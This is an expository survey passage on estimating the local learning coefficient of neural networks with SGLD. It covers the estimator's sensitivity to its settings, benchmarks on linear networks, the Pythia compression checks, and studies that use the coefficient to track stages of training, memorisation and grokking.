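Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a whole parameter space, but interpretability researchers study a single trained network. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the definition to a single parameter setting and showed how to estimate the resulting coefficient with gradient steps much like those of ordinary training. In late 2025, Urdshals and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other approach that works for large networks.

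### The local learning coefficient

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the average loss $L$, and take a ball around it in which no parameter setting has lower loss. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the volume of the part of the ball with loss within $\varepsilon$ of $L(w^*)$ follows Watanabe's volume law, with exponent $\lambda(w^*)$ and multiplicity $m(w^*)$. The exponent is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). To connect the LLC to the free energy of the ball, Lau and colleagues also require that no setting in the ball with the same loss as $w^*$ has a lower LLC.

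The local learning coefficient (LLC) at a point is defined using a ball small enough to exclude parts of the low-loss set with a smaller coefficient. For example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero on the lines $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$. Near $(0, 1)$ it behaves like $w_1^2$, so the LLC there is $1/2$. Near $(1, 0)$ it behaves like $w_2^4$, so the LLC there is $1/4$, as it is at the origin. A ball around $(0, 1)$ that reached the line $w_2 = 0$ would have the exponent $1/4$ instead of $1/2$. Watanabe's global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the minimum-loss points, which is $1/4$ here.

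Lau and colleagues present the LLC as a measure of complexity, and Barez and colleagues describe it the same way in their survey. Like Murfet in his reply to Skalse, Lau and colleagues mean complexity relative to a particular model. They construct a model in which a random lookup table has a lower LLC than the identity function.

### The estimator

Under the tempered posterior that WBIC uses, the average total loss is about $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda/\beta$. Watanabe needed two temperatures to extract $\lambda$ because he didn't know the loss at the best setting $w_0$. Lau and colleagues replaced $w_0$ with the trained setting $w^*$, so they needed only one temperature.

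They also have to keep the sampler near $w^*$. A hard boundary is awkward to sample within, so they use a penalty that grows with distance. The result is the localized tempered posterior,

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where the expectation is over that posterior. The estimate is small if the loss hardly rises when the weights move around near $w^*$.

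Nobody has proved that this converges to the LLC. Watanabe's proofs extend to the version with the penalty, but Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient in the resulting formula equals the LLC under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. Some condition is necessary because, if $\gamma$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the penalty acts like an ordinary prior that is positive everywhere, and a better region far away would eventually dominate the posterior.

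### Running the sampler

Sampling a billion weights exactly is out of the question. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) approximates it by taking noisy gradient steps, using a small random batch of data for each one:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is standard Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for each weight at each step. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step. An estimate proceeds as follows.

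1. Choose the data and the loss. The loss has to be a negative log-likelihood, and the estimate describes the geometry for that data only. For the Pythia language models, Urdshals and colleagues used text from the Pile, the models' training data, in stretches of 2,048 tokens.
2. Set $n\beta$. The theory calls for $\beta = 1/\log n$, but Urdshals and colleagues found this too small for stable estimates and fixed $n\beta$ at 30. Their remark presumably refers to a small $n$, such as their batch of 32 sequences, for which $n/\log n$ is about 9. For a million examples it would be 72,000.
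3. Set $\gamma$. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a region wide enough to capture the minimum but too narrow to include its neighbours. On its own, the penalty confines each weight to a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt\gamma$. Urdshals and colleagues used $\gamma = 300$, which gives 0.058.
4. Set the step size and the number of steps, and start the chain at $w^*$. Urdshals and colleagues lowered the step size from $10^{-3}$ for the 14-million-parameter model to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for the one with 6.9 billion. They ran four chains of 100 or 200 steps.
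5. Discard the early steps, called burn-in, because the chain starts at the minimum and takes time to spread out.
6. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$. The batch losses computed for the gradients can serve for the average, which saves extra passes over the data.
7. Plot the loss along each chain. It should rise and then level off. A loss that is still climbing means the chain is too short, sudden spikes suggest that the step size is too large, and a loss below the starting value means that $w^*$ wasn't a minimum.

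For the largest Pythia model, one estimate took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 GPU.

### What the estimate counts

A loss that is exactly quadratic shows how much these settings matter. Take one direction with curvature $\mu$, so that the loss rises by $\tfrac12\mu w^2$ at distance $w$ from the minimum. The localized posterior is then a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$. The average rise in loss is $\tfrac12\mu$ times that variance, so the direction contributes

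$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. The contribution is close to $1/2$ if $\mu$ is much larger than $\gamma/n\beta$, and close to 0 if $\mu$ is much smaller. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, write the penalty without the factor of $\tfrac12$, so their $\gamma$ confines the chain twice as strongly as the same number here.

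Suppose a model has three directions, with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.0001. It is a regular model, so its true LLC is $3/2$.

| $n\beta/\gamma$ | $\mu = 100$ | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 0.0001$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| $10^6$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.50 |

At the first setting, the estimator treats the third direction as flat. That may reasonably describe the model at that resolution, but an estimate therefore has little meaning without the values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$.

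Raising $n\beta$ brings the estimate closer to the true value but makes sampling harder. In each step, the gradient and the penalty multiply the chain's distance from the minimum along each direction by $1 - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$. If $\epsilon(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$ is more than 4, the chain overshoots by increasing amounts and diverges, so the steepest direction limits the step size for all directions. With $\gamma = 1$ and $n\beta = 10^6$, the limit in this example is $4 \times 10^{-8}$. At a tenth of that step size, the steepest direction contributes about 11% too much, and the shallowest takes around 2.5 million steps to get most of the way to its final spread. After 100,000 steps, the shallowest direction contributes about 0.02 instead of 0.495. The loss would look level throughout, because the slow drift is much smaller than the random fluctuations.

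The usual remedy is preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size, larger where gradients have been small. This helps when the loss is steeper along some weights than others, but it helps less when a shallow direction combines many weights.

### Tests on linear networks

The first version of the method recovered known coefficients only in models with two parameters. Furman and Lau tested it on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact global coefficient. They chose the number of layers, the layer widths and the weights at random, and reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the networks more degenerate. Each network generated its own training data, so they knew weights that fit the true function exactly and could start the sampler there. The estimates followed the theoretical values over several orders of magnitude, in networks with up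 to 100 million parameters. They also followed the theoretical values when the sampler started from a minimum found by SGD.

Furman and Lau point out that Aoyagi's value is the smallest LLC among the best settings, but they measured the LLC at a random one. The two can differ considerably, for example with two 10-by-10 matrices whose product should be zero. If both matrices are zero, the LLC is 37.5, the global value. If the first is the identity and the second is zero, the product stays zero only if the second matrix stays zero, so 100 directions raise the loss quadratically and the LLC is 50. An accurate estimate at that setting would look a third too high when compared with Aoyagi's value.

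For nonlinear networks there is no exact value to check estimates against, so Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The slower sampler computes gradients on the full dataset and rejects some steps to correct for their finite size. The two gave nearly identical estimates for datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples, which suggests that using small batches does little harm. But both samplers used the same step size, so both could have moved too slowly in the same directions.

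Lau and colleagues also checked whether their estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) change sensibly with training settings. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. They don't know the true LLC of these networks, so they recommend comparing estimates only between models in the same context.

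### A benchmark for samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed the mismatch between local and global values by using a 2024 result on the geometry of linear networks to construct settings whose own LLCs they could compute. "Special" settings are the most degenerate, and Aoyagi's formula gives their LLCs exactly. Networks with these settings had up to about 100 million parameters. "Generic" settings are usually less degenerate, and computing their LLCs requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited those networks to about 10,000 parameters.

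Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five samplers at many step sizes. Each sampler's average error was near zero at some step size, but plain SGLD also diverged in a significant fraction of runs at those step sizes. Two preconditioned versions, based on the training methods RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less, and more often ranked networks in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, it returns values far above $d/2$, the maximum possible for a network with $d$ parameters, or no number at all. In a four-layer language model, plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate estimates without any warning sign.

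The errors also depend on the quantity being measured. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic settings but consistently underestimated at special ones, while the preconditioned samplers overestimated at generic settings. When two networks, or two stages of training, differ in degeneracy, part of the difference between their estimates could therefore come from the sampler.

Existing proofs that SGLD converges generally don't cover deep linear networks, because they require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, and the loss of a linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$. For $f(x) = abx$ with true slope 0, the gradient grows as the cube of the distance along the line $a = b$. With $n\beta = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, if a chain reaches $a = b = 3$, the next step moves both weights to about $-10.5$, and the step after that moves them to several hundred.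 Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC at a best setting is always half the local codimension, which is the dimension of the whole space minus the local dimension of the set of best settings. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the loss $w^4$ has codimension 1, but its LLC is $1/4$ instead of $1/2$. Duplicate tanh units create directions of this kind, so a sampler that scores perfectly on linear networks could still measure them incorrectly.

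### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues used compression as an independent check for large transformers. If many nearby settings of the weights work about as well as the trained one, rounding the weights should reduce performance only slightly. They support this idea with a theorem about sending data to a receiver who already has the network's architecture. The sender first transmits a setting of the weights to limited precision, then the data in a code based on that setting. If the model can represent the true distribution, the best such scheme they construct produces a message that is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ longer than one coded with that distribution, apart from a bounded term.

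The step from there to rounding is less formal. Rounding $d$ weights to a grid divides the space into small cells. Requiring a cell to have no more volume than the low-loss set at tolerance $\varepsilon$ gives roughly

$$\text{bits per weight} \approx \frac{\lambda(w^*)}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

A cell can satisfy this condition and still extend outside a long, thin low-loss set, so the formula is a guide rather than a bound.

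Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. This number rose with the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC). After leaving out some checkpoints, they fitted a straight line to this relationship for each model, with $R^2$ of about 0.98 or more.

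That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rise during training. The paper's plots of compressibility against training step look much like its plots against the LLC. Any other measure that rose steadily over the same checkpoints could have fitted about as well.

Other kinds of compression tracked the LLC less closely. When the team replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the LLC rose, but levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend, whereas adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave more complicated results. The results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

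The estimates were in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues list as unrealistic for models of this size. The settings may explain this. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, a direction in the quadratic example needs a curvature of 10 to contribute $1/4$, half its full value. A direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.045, and one where the loss rises as $w^4$ contributes about 0.001 instead of $1/4$. For directions this shallow, the estimate is roughly the sum of the curvatures multiplied by $n\beta/2\gamma$. Lau and colleagues note that an older measure of flatness, the rise in loss when Gaussian noise is added to the weights, also reduces to a multiple of this sum. Murfet and colleagues criticised curvature as a measure of flatness because it misses degeneracy, and the LLC estimate may have much the same limitation at these settings.

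The tolerated rise in loss is also large. The estimate is 30 times the average rise, so at an estimate of 100, the sampled networks' loss is about 3.3 higher per token than the trained network's. On average, they give the correct next token a probability about 28 times lower. Chains like these may have left the region where the trained network's predictions are preserved, and later work tested this directly.

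If the estimates were the true LLCs, the formula would also predict far too few bits. With $\lambda = 300$, 14 million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives about 0.00002 bits per weight. The constant $c$ in the volume law, which the formula leaves out, would then have to account for almost all of the precision needed for rounding. The study therefore supports using the estimate as an indicator of sensitivity within one training run, but provides little evidence about whether its value is right.

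### Weights that are not at a minimum

The definition of the LLC assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, but training often stops before it gets to one. The chain can then reach settings with lower loss than its starting point, which lowers the estimate.

To see how strong the effect is, add a direction in which the loss isn't flat but has a constant slope $g$. The posterior in that direction is a bell curve centred at $-n\beta g/\gamma$, so the contribution to the estimate is

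$$-\frac{(n\beta g)^2}{\gamma}.$$

With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, a direction with a slope of 0.01 contributes −1 to the estimate. Adding it to the three directions in the earlier example lowers the estimate from 1.00 to 0.00, and a slope of 0.02 would lower it to −3.00. A true LLC can't be negative, because the volume of the low-loss set can't grow as the tolerance shrinks, so a negative estimate is clearly wrong. The error is harder to notice in a large network, where thousands of steep directions can outweigh the slopes and leave an estimate that is too low but still looks reasonable.

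Linear networks don't test this well, since training can bring them very close to a minimum. Measuring how far the network's outputs move, instead of how much its loss rises, can avoid the problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network's predictions, which is zero at the trained setting by definition. The paper estimates the volume of the surrounding region directly from a small number of samples and doesn't need the $\gamma$ penalty, which it calls ad hoc. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed their behavioural loss for a similar reason.

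### The same network in different coordinates

The LLC doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the parameters. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies volumes near $w^*$ by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which changes $c$ in the volume law but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues point out that this argument works only in the limit of zero tolerance, because the volume at any fixed tolerance does change.

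The estimator uses a fixed tolerance and a penalty based on ordinary distance between weights. In $f(x) = abx$, the settings $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function, and the LLC is $1/2$ at both. The curvature across the curve of solutions is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, the quadratic formula gives an estimate of 0.08 at the first setting and 0.45 at the second.

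Furman and Lau tested this kind of rescaling on ReLU networks. The estimates stayed constant as they varied the scaling factor over eight orders of magnitude, but they had set the preconditioner by hand to match each factor. In a real network nobody knows the right factors, so an algorithm has to learn the preconditioner from the gradients. Even a perfect preconditioner would only help the chain move faster. It wouldn't change the penalty, which is the same for a move of 0.1 in any weight.

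Ordinary software choices can therefore affect an estimate. For example, Urdshals and colleagues used versions of the Pythia models in which the scaling weights of the normalization layers had been multiplied into the next layer, which changes the coordinates but not the function the model computes.

### One neighbourhood of a larger set

The argument for studying geometry began with the whole set of low-loss settings, but the estimator explores only a small part of it, around one checkpoint. In the two-unit tanh network, the setting with a dead unit and the setting with duplicate units belong to the same connected set of solutions, but they are about 1.6 apart, which is 27 standard deviations of the penalty at $\gamma = 300$. A chain that starts at one has practically no chance of reaching the other, so its samples don't show that a second arrangement exists.

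The size of the neighbourhood is uncertain. The penalty, the loss and the length of the chain all limit how far the weights move, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the question of which region a chain effectively covers as central and open.

This weakens the second step of the original argument, that the shape of the low-loss set governs which solutions learning favours. Explaining a preference with free energy requires comparing regions. In the earlier example, solution A was favoured over solution B because A's coefficient was 10 and B's was 60, but a researcher with one trained network can measure only one of the two coefficients. Unless the researcher finds the alternative solution in some other way, the LLC of a checkpoint can't explain why training ended there. It doesn't give Watanabe's generalization error either, since that depends on the smallest coefficient among all the best settings.

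The estimate may also miss some of the most informative geometry. If $f(x) = abx$ has learned slope 0 and training stopped at $(0, 5)$, the chain samples only around a single flat line. The crossing at the origin, which exists only because the slope is zero, is too far away to affect the estimate.

A researcher can still measure how strongly a particular network depends on its weights and compare the result with the same measurement at another checkpoint. A refined local learning coefficient (LLC) makes this possible for one component at a time. Distant solutions may not matter much for explaining how that network works. But finding out whether the data forced the network into its mechanism, or whether a retrained copy might work differently, would require training and measuring more networks.

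## Following the geometry through training, 2023 to 2026

Developmental interpretability relies on comparing LLC estimates from different checkpoints of a training run, with the sampler's settings held fixed. These comparisons are useful to an interpreter only if a change in the estimate reflects a change in the network's internal structure, but the loss and the size of the weights also change during training.

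### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough that they could calculate the exact LLC of several solutions. Researchers at Anthropic had designed it in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This version compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the six:

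$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Only one of the six inputs is non-zero at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. The matrix $W$ has two rows and six columns, so each input $i$ has a point $W_i$ in the plane. When input $i$ is active, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i\, x_i + b_j)$. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are at least 90 degrees apart, their dot product isn't positive, and output $j$ stays at zero as it should.

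Four points fit 90 degrees apart, forming a square. The network then reconstructs four inputs perfectly and outputs zero for the other two, which gives an average squared error of 1/9. A regular pentagon or hexagon represents more inputs, but neighbouring points are less than 90 degrees apart and interfere. Negative biases suppress part of the interference. Chen and colleagues proved that all these polygons are critical points, meaning points where the loss has zero slope.

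| Solution | Average squared error | $\lambda$ | Sum of squared weights in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The network has 18 parameters. Rotating all the points together doesn't change the output, which leaves 17 directions and gives the hexagon $\lambda = 17/2$. In the pentagon, the unused sixth point and its negative bias can also vary, so only 14 directions affect the loss and $\lambda = 7$. The second solution removes this extra freedom by setting the sixth bias to 1/12, the average value of the sixth input, and always outputting that constant.

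In this model, $\lambda$ doesn't measure the size of the weights. It rises by 1.5 from the first pentagon to the second although $W$ stays the same, and it stays at 8.5 from the second pentagon to the hexagon although the weights grow.

Chen and colleagues looked for Bayesian phase transitions by sampling the posterior at different numbers of examples $n$ and classifying each sample by its polygon. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between $n = 600$ and $n = 700$, close to the transition they had predicted near 600. With noise of variance 1, the loss and $\lambda$ terms alone would put the crossover at about 1,000 examples, so the agreement also depends on lower-order terms at this sample size.

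They then trained the network by SGD, starting some runs near a square and 400 others at samples from the posterior for $n = 100$. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of known critical points, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss dropped. Some estimates for highly degenerate solutions were negative, but the ranking of the solutions was still correct.

Chen and colleagues hypothesized that every such jump in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, which they called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their evidence is partial, because most of the jumps they list are between variants of the square, where the loss isn't analytic and Watanabe's conditions fail. They analyzed two of these jumps, and the results were inconclusive.

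In this model, not every transition in the posterior appears during SGD. The transition from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest one in the posterior, but Chen and colleagues never saw it during SGD. Runs that reached the pentagon went on to the version of the pentagon with a positive sixth bias. To leading order, the posterior never favours that version over the hexagon, because the hexagon has the same $\lambda$ and a lower loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that SGD can miss a Bayesian transition when the two solutions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

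### Stages in two small transformers

No exact learning coefficients are known for transformers, so LLC estimates can't be checked against them. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout training and checked whether changes in the estimate coincided with changes they could observe in other ways.

They trained a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters, and a regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Each training sequence for the regression transformer contains pairs $(x, y)$ with $y = t \cdot x$ plus noise, where the vector $t$ is hidden and differs between sequences. The model has to predict each $y$ from the pairs before it. Using earlier parts of the input in this way, without changing any weights, is called in-context learning.

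Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by smoothing the LLC curve and calculating its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They put a boundary wherever the slope reached zero or came close to it. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, where the posterior settles around one solution before moving to the next. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for a near-zero slope, but once these are fixed, researchers don't have to make any further judgments.

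| Stage | Training steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It begins to use position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
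| LM5 | after 17,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The regression model learns to predict roughly zero whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | None |

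The heads in LM3 and LM4 form an induction circuit, which continues patterns that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose the name "Dursley" has already appeared, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The first-layer heads mark each token with the one before it. When "D" appears again, the second-layer heads find the token marked with "D", which is "urs", and make the model more likely to predict it next.

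This circuit doesn't fit neatly into the stages. Hoogland and colleagues found that its heads began reading from each other's outputs in LM2, before the attention patterns or predictions showed any sign of induction. They found no significant change that would explain LM5 or LR5, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still describes the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

The LLC estimate fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues partly explain the falls in the regression model by normalization weights that are zero. A zero weight blocks whatever passes through its dimension, so other weights can vary without affecting the output, as they can around a dead unit. They have no comparable explanation for LM3. The falls also don't fit the usual account of Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC. A falling LLC at constant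 loss would lower the free energy too, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

### Changes in loss, slope and weight size

A new ability usually lowers the loss. The LLC estimate can change for reasons unrelated to structure. Any remaining slope in the loss at a checkpoint lowers the estimate, so it can rise as training reduces the slope, even if the degeneracy stays the same. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to each checkpoint, but they say no theory yet explains why the method works away from minima.

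The estimate can also change with the size of the weights, even when the function and the true LLC stay the same, as in the earlier example of $f(x) = abx$.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds. Stages LM1 to LM4 and LR1 to LR5 appeared in every run, while LM5 split further in three of the five. This rules out an accident of one run, but if loss and weight size follow the same course in every run, repetition can't separate them from structure. Hoogland and colleagues also plotted the total size of the weights beside the LLC, which lets readers compare the two curves but doesn't hold either quantity constant.

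The comparison with curvature is more informative. In the regression model, standard curvature measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC estimate was still rising, so the estimate reflected something that these measures missed, at least in this model. Hoogland and colleagues didn't make this comparison for the language model. The regression model's loss curve already shows two of its boundaries clearly, but the language model's doesn't.

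The stages also match behaviours less closely than the table suggests. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then searched for measurements that changed between them. A network changes in many ways during training, so such a search is likely to find something in most intervals. They found nothing for LM5 and LR5, so success wasn't guaranteed, but predicting each change before looking for it would be a stronger test. Hoogland and colleagues call for experiments that establish a causal link.

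### A general solution that fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) started from a prediction in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They changed the regression problem so that every hidden vector came from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, called tasks. A transformer can then do well in two ways.

The first is to memorise the list and average its tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. If $E_m$ is the total squared error of task $t_m$ on those examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, the estimate of the hidden vector is

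$$\hat t = \frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\, t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}.$$

The second is ridge regression, which ignores the list and fits any vector to the examples, with a penalty on large values:

$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

Suppose $x$ is a single number and the list contains the slopes 1 and 3. Given one example, $(1, 5)$, and the noise variance of 0.125 that Carroll and colleagues used, the memorising method estimates a slope of 3 and ridge regression estimates 4.44. If the true slope is 5, more examples bring the ridge estimate closer to 5, but the memorising estimate stays at 3. Memorising has the lower expected loss on tasks from the list.

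Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters at many values of $M$. The trained networks behaved as if they had memorised the list of tasks when there were 128 or fewer, and like ridge regression when there were 362 or more. With 16 to 128 tasks, networks first moved towards ridge regression and then towards memorising, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose.

The free energy formula suggests why. Ridge regression corresponds to solution A in the earlier example, with a higher loss and a lower coefficient, and memorising corresponds to B. As $M$ grows, the loss advantage of memorising should shrink, and its LLC should grow because there is more to memorise. The network should therefore favour memorising a short list from the start, but learn ridge regression before memorising a longer one.

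The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with $M$ and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour first appeared. It levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the memorising method. Carroll and colleagues had expected it to keep rising. They estimated LLCs only for fully trained networks and took the value for ridge regression from networks trained on long lists. The results support the predicted ordering, but they don't show that any one network's LLC rose as the network moved away from ridge regression.

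Another prediction failed. Memorising has a lower loss than ridge regression for every finite $M$, so a Bayesian learner with enough data should eventually switch to memorising. The networks trained with 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues couldn't determine why, but the possible reasons they list include limited capacity, too little training, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning.

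### Memorising and generalizing on modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. The standard example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a number $p$. If $p = 53$, then 30 + 40 gives 17. The network trains on part of the addition table and has to predict the rest.

Grokking is a useful test because the training loss stays close to zero while the network replaces memorised answers with a rule. If the LLC changes during that period, a large fall in training loss can't be the reason.

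An early experiment in October 2023 estimated the LLC of fully trained modular addition networks and found that it grew in proportion to the modulus $p$. The experiment also included networks trained on random tables, which they could fit only by memorising. For these networks, the LLC grew roughly as $p^2$, the number of entries in the table, although the pattern weakened for tables larger than about 25 by 25. Because the architecture was the same in both cases, this control helps to connect the LLC with what the networks had learned.

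A network can solve modular addition with several parallel circuits, but in this experiment the LLC estimate didn't reveal how many it had. Networks trained with the largest $p$ had between four and seven circuits, yet their estimates were within about 10% of each other.

### Predicting when a network will grok

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy can predict how long a transition takes. In chemistry, the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products. By analogy, Lakkapragada proposed that the time a network takes to go from memorizing to generalizing grows exponentially with the fall in free energy.

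He trained 500 networks on 40% of the addition table for $p = 53$, and 168 of them grokked. The fitted line's slope had the sign he expected, but the fit was poor. The expected sign is also hard to check, because the paper defines the change as the starting free energy minus the final one and then calls it negative, which would mean that the free energy rises.

Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 copies of the toy model of superposition, treating each large drop in the loss as a transition. This time the slope had the opposite sign, and it changed sign again when he used a cruder way of detecting drops. He called the result inconclusive.

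Both results provide little evidence about the free energy account, because the test doesn't measure the barrier between valleys. Valleys of very different depths can have a low barrier between them, and equally deep valleys can have a high one. The depths determine where the posterior ends up, but the barrier affects how long a noisy search takes to get there. Lakkapragada lists a method for measuring such barriers as future work.

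He also compared LLC estimates with theory in simpler models. For linear networks made from a $100 \times r$ matrix and an $r \times 100$ matrix, the LLC should be $\tfrac12 r(200 - r)$. The estimates followed a curve of this shape, but with coefficients about 13% too low. For polynomials of degree $d$, the estimates were well below the expected value of about $d/2$, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval.

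Lakkapragada attributes the low polynomial estimates to singularities created by restricting the inputs. That can't be right, because two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points and so can't match throughout an interval. The sampler's limited resolution is a more likely cause. With inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature for the coefficient of $x^{10}$ is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, so the estimator treats that direction as flat. For degrees above 499, his 500 training examples also leave some combinations of coefficients undetermined.

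### Comparing memorising and generalizing solutions

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues distinguish which solution the posterior favours from when SGD finds it. The memorizing and generalizing solutions both have training loss near zero, and they argue that the posterior favours the generalizing one because its LLC is lower. When SGD finds it depends on the training process, and they study that timing only by experiment.

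They derived formulas for networks with one hidden layer of $K$ units, each of which squares its input. For modular addition, each unit has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the function unchanged, so each unit has $3p - 1$ directions that matter. For a typical generalizing solution this gives

$$\lambda = \tfrac12 K(3p - 1).$$

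For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the incoming weights stay fixed at their random starting values and training changes only the outgoing weights. Under this assumption, the LLC lies between $\tfrac12 p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac12 pK$ if $K$ is larger than $2p - 1$ but much smaller than $p^2$.

These formulas don't support the claim that generalizing solutions have the lower LLC. With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the generalizing solution has an LLC of 80,896, while the memorizing one has at most 27,136. The comparison is uneven because the first figure covers both layers of weights and the second only one. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer than $K$ distinct units. For its LLC to fall below 27,136, the generalizing solution would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 units.

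In the experiments, the final LLC rose linearly with both $p$ and $K$, as the formula predicts. This is weak support for the formula, because the total number of weights, $3pK$, and the upper limit for memorising, $\tfrac12 pK$, are also linear in both. The LLC also depended more strongly on width than in the 2023 experiment, where larger networks had only slightly higher estimates. The two studies used different architectures, so either result could be specific to its network.

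The evidence from training curves is better. In 100 runs with $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the average LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out data improved. Training accuracy hardly changed during this fall. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC from training data alone, yet its curve resembled the held-out loss curve. They report repeating the experiment with other values of $p$, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

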